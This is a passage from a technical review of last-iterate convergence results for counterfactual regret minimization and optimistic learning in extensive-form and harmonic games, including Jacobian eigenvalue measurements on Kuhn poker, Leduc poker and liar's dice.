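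However, the condition fails if every equilibrium avoids at least one move that leads to another decision by the same player, because the game then has no full-reach equilibrium.

For games that have one, Zhang and colleagues proved that CFR has bounded regret at every information set when the learners are IR-PRM⁺ with extragradient updates or AdOGD with simultaneous or extragradient updates. The gap is then of order 1/T for the average strategies and 1/√T for the best iterate. The algorithms do not take the weights as input, which matters because the weights depend on the unknown equilibrium, but the constants in the bounds grow as the smallest weight shrinks.

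Sullins and Kash extended these results to IR-PCFR⁺ with the previous payoffs as predictions, under both simultaneous and alternating updates. Their proof must track the length of a regret vector at every information set, instead of just two lengths, and how fast each one grows depends on how all the others move.

The proof uses a threshold for each learner's length, above which further growth adds little to the combined bound. The threshold is proportional to the number of information sets and to the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. With 12 information sets, two actions each and equal weights, as in Kuhn poker, it is about 3,300·L², where L measures how fast the learner's payoffs can change with the strategies. If the smallest weight were 0.001 instead of 1, the threshold would be a thousand times higher. Once enough learners have passed their thresholds, the weighted Minty condition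 bounds all the lengths together.

Under alternating updates, player 2's regrets again involve its strategies from the previous round. Sullins and Kash show that the resulting change in payoff can reduce the weighted sum by at most the growth of the regret vectors, and that this growth is finite over the whole run.

The guarantees for the current strategies match those proved for matrix games. The gap goes to zero, the sequence-form strategies approach the set of equilibria, and the best iterate has a gap of order 1/√T. These results give no rate for the last iterate and do not show that the strategies converge to a single equilibrium. They also do not cover PCFR⁺, whose regret vectors can get shorter.

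RTCFR⁺ perturbs the game so that every action has probability at least γ. Every equilibrium of the perturbed game then reaches every decision point with positive probability, but some weights can be as small as a product of several γ's.

### Linear rates in harmonic games

The weighted Minty condition also holds in harmonic games, which can have many players. In a harmonic game, the players' gains from all one-player switches, multiplied by fixed positive weights, add up to zero at every combination of actions. Matching pennies with a stake of 1 is an example. If both coins show heads, the row player would lose 2 by switching and the column player would gain 2. Zhang and colleagues linked harmonic games to CFR, which is ordinary learning in a many-player game if each information set is treated as a separate player with counterfactual payoffs.

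*Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) proves that optimistic and extragradient follow-the-regularized-leader with a small fixed step size have a linear last-iterate rate in harmonic games. The proof uses a divergence from equilibrium that stays constant if the players learn continuously in time but increases with ordinary discrete steps. A step that used the next round's payoffs would decrease it, and optimistic and extragradient updates approximate such a step closely enough to decrease it too. Under a regularity condition on the game, each decrease is at least a fixed fraction of the remaining divergence, which gives the linear rate.

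The result extends beyond matrix-type games with many players. It applies to any bounded, Lipschitz payoffs for which each player's loss is convex in that player's own strategy, provided the other assumptions hold. Counterfactual payoffs have these properties, because F_j does not depend on z_j. The other assumptions are more restrictive for CFR:

- **Equality instead of inequality.** The weighted sum has to be exactly zero for every z, at a point z* where every action has positive probability. In CFR this requires a fully mixed equilibrium, against which all strategies of the opponent earn the same. If the sure payoff in the example tree were 0, entering with probability 1/2 and tossing fair coins would be such an equilibrium. If it were −1, player 1 would always enter. The equilibrium would still have full reach, but the weighted sum would be 1 − e, which is positive whenever player 1 might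 stay out.
- **Regularity.** The derivative of the payoffs, in suitable coordinates, must be invertible at every equilibrium that the method can reach from its starting point. This always holds if the payoffs are linear in the joint strategy. Counterfactual payoffs are not, so one would have to check it for each game.
- **The learning rule.** The penalty has to become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, as it does in multiplicative weights. Regret matching regularly sets probabilities to zero.
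- **The step size.** It must be fixed and at most 1/(880·κ), or less if the payoffs change quickly, where κ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If some information set has an equilibrium reach of 0.01 and another has 1, the step size can be at most 1/88,000. The guaranteed rate depends on the square of the step size.

The theorem can therefore apply to CFR with optimistic multiplicative weights at each information set, if the game has a fully mixed equilibrium and satisfies the regularity condition. It does not apply to Kuhn poker, which has no fully mixed equilibrium, because a player using a fully mixed strategy would sometimes call a bet with the Jack and lose 2 instead of folding and losing 1. The theorem also does not apply to PCFR⁺ or IR-PCFR⁺, because their step sizes are not fixed.

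### Measurements on sequential games

Li and Huang tested in two ways whether their result for matrix games extends to sequential games. In a matrix game with a unique equilibrium, they can calculate the linear rate of IREG-PRM⁺ near that equilibrium from the payoff matrix and the limiting lengths of the regret vectors.

The first test used Kuhn poker and four-card Goofspiel, written as matrices with one row or column for each complete plan and identical plans merged. Neither game has a unique equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply, but its formula was still accurate. It predicted that errors shrink by a factor of 0.9499 per round on Kuhn poker and 0.9897 on Goofspiel, or about 45 and 220 rounds per additional correct digit. The measured slopes differed from the predictions by less than half a per cent. In both games the limiting step size was well below the level at which errors would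 stop shrinking.

These runs do not test CFR, because the learner chooses among complete plans. The method also quickly becomes impractical as games grow, because the number of plans becomes too large. Leduc poker has at least 6·10⁴⁴ plans, and liar's dice has at least 5·10⁷.

For the second test, Li and Huang ran IR-PCFR⁺ on the trees themselves. They treated one round as a map from all the regret totals to their new values and estimated its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives, by changing each total slightly. The size of each eigenvalue is the factor by which a small error in the corresponding direction grows or shrinks per round.

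Many eigenvalues are exactly 1 for harmless reasons. Scaling up the regret vector at an information set leaves the strategy there unchanged, so each information set with a nonzero vector contributes at least one such eigenvalue. An information set whose payoffs are all zero, like player 2's coin toss in the example, contributes one for every action. Li and Huang therefore discarded all eigenvalues larger than 1 − 10⁻⁵ and reported the largest of the rest. The table shows the values halfway through each run.

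| Game | Largest eigenvalue kept | Largest of all | Measured rate relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.868787 | not reported | 0.989 |
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 0.943564 | not reported | 1.008 |
| Kuhn poker, 6 cards | 0.960291 | 1.00000 | 0.996 |
| Leduc poker | 0.999988 | not reported | 0.990 |
| Leduc poker, 4 ranks | 0.999950 | not reported | 0.957 |
| Leduc poker, 3×3 deck | 0.999954 | 1.00000 | 1.064 |
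| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 0.999985 | 1.00000 | undetermined |
| Liar's dice, 4 sides | 0.999968 | 1.00057 | undetermined |
| Liar's dice, 5 sides | 0.999990 | 1.00005 | undetermined |

The values in the second column are below 1 by construction, so they are not evidence of stability. Testing stability requires all the eigenvalues, and the numerical derivatives are not accurate enough to distinguish an unstable direction from a cluster of eigenvalues that are all exactly 1. The value of 1.00057 for liar's dice, if real, would multiply an error by about 3 over the 2,000 rounds of the run. But an error of 3·10⁻⁷ in the derivatives is enough to shift some repeated eigenvalues by that much.

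The largest eigenvalue kept also does not always give the rate at which the gap shrinks. On liar's dice with four sides, the gap shrank by about 5 per cent per round, or tenfold every 42 rounds. The largest eigenvalue kept, 0.999968, would mean a tenfold reduction only every 72,000 rounds. Some errors in the regret totals apparently shrink extremely slowly without noticeably affecting the gap. For the three Leduc games with a comparison, Li and Huang therefore used the eigenvalue of the direction that determines how fast the gap shrinks, and their prediction was within about 6 per cent of the measured rate.

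On Kuhn poker with six cards, a numerical Jacobian measured early in the run gave 0.999983. Measured halfway through, it gave 0.960291, almost exactly the factor of 0.960142 by which the gap shrank. The numerical Jacobian therefore accounts for the observed rate on the six games with a comparison. But it is measured near the end point of one run, and does not predict whether the run will get there or at what rate.

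Linear convergence is also harder to observe in larger game trees. Li and Huang fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the gap. R² was at least 0.999 on six-card Kuhn poker and four-sided liar's dice, but only 0.57 on Leduc poker with five ranks, where the gap was still 1.1·10⁻⁶ after 200,000 rounds. On six-sided liar's dice, the gap was 1.9·10⁻⁵ after 30,000 rounds, and the Jacobian was too large to fit in memory.

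Li and Huang also used the learners' own quantities to monitor progress. In a matrix game near a unique equilibrium, the squared lengths of the regret vectors grow in proportion to the squared gap. For trees, they added up the squared corrections that all learners make when payoffs differ from predictions. On a log-log scale, the growth of this sum correlated with the gap at 0.998 on Kuhn poker and 0.997 on Leduc poker. After a single calibration, this growth estimated the gap to within a factor of 1.8 on Kuhn and 3.2 on Leduc.

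They could thus compute the exact gap only once every 126 and 64 rounds on average. But this saves little time on these games, because computing the gap takes less than 9 per cent as long as a round of the solver. No theorem guarantees that the estimate stays accurate on other trees.

### Where the matrix-game proof stops

Li and Huang's proof that IREG-PRM⁺ converges linearly near the equilibrium of a matrix game starts from norm saturation. This step still holds in CFR under full reach, because the regret vectors at all information sets have bounded lengths. Without full reach, the weighted sum does not limit the movement of learners with weight zero, so the argument no longer bounds any of the lengths.

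The next step identifies the end points of the dynamics, which in a matrix game correspond exactly to the equilibria. At an end point in a tree, every learner must play a best response to its counterfactual payoffs, which is more than an equilibrium requires. In the example, player 1 may stay out and toss a fair coin while player 2 always shows heads. This is an equilibrium, but player 1's coin learner still moves towards heads. The end points are therefore only some of the equilibria, and they need not form a convex set.

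Convergence to a single equilibrium relied on a potential that never falls. With the reach probabilities as weights, the same potential works in a tree:

V_t = Σ_j w_j · z*_jᵀr_j,

where r_j is the regret vector at j. It cannot fall, by the inequality behind the weighted Minty condition. But it contains no information about the sets that the equilibrium z* does not reach. A run may approach an equilibrium without full reach even if the game has another one with it, and the potential then does not prevent the strategies at the unreached sets from drifting.

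Li and Huang's proof that the strategies contract near equilibrium also assumes that the equilibrium is unique. For matrix games, this fails only for an exceptional set of payoff matrices, but in a game tree it can fail for ordinary payoffs. If every payoff in the example changes by up to 0.1, player 1 still stays out and player 2 still has infinitely many equilibrium strategies.

Uniqueness also ensures that unused actions earn strictly less than the used ones, so their regret totals drop to zero in a single round near the equilibrium. When the opponent's moves do not lead to an information set, all the actions there earn the same, so no regret total drops to zero. Full reach does not prevent this, because it concerns each player's own moves. In the Kuhn equilibrium where the first player always checks, every weight is 1, yet the second player's learners for facing a bet get no payoffs.

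The final step of the proof calculates how small errors near the equilibrium change from one round to the next. Near a matrix-game equilibrium, the players' strategies have equal and opposite effects on each other's payoffs. This makes errors rotate, and the extragradient step shrinks them if the step size is small enough. In the example tree, the two coin learners influence each other with strengths 0.5 and −0.5e, which are equal and opposite only if e = 1. Player 1's own coin also affects the payoff of entering, but whether player 1 enters does not affect the coin's payoffs.

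Near a fully mixed equilibrium, the reach weights restore the balance, and the effects of a player's own later moves cancel because the player is indifferent between them. This suggests that the calculation could carry over to games with such an equilibrium. Li and Huang say the general case would need a separate payoff matrix for each information set, coupled through the counterfactual weights, and they leave this open. Even for matrix games, they leave open whether norm saturation gives an explicit rate under alternating updates, which practical CFR solvers use.
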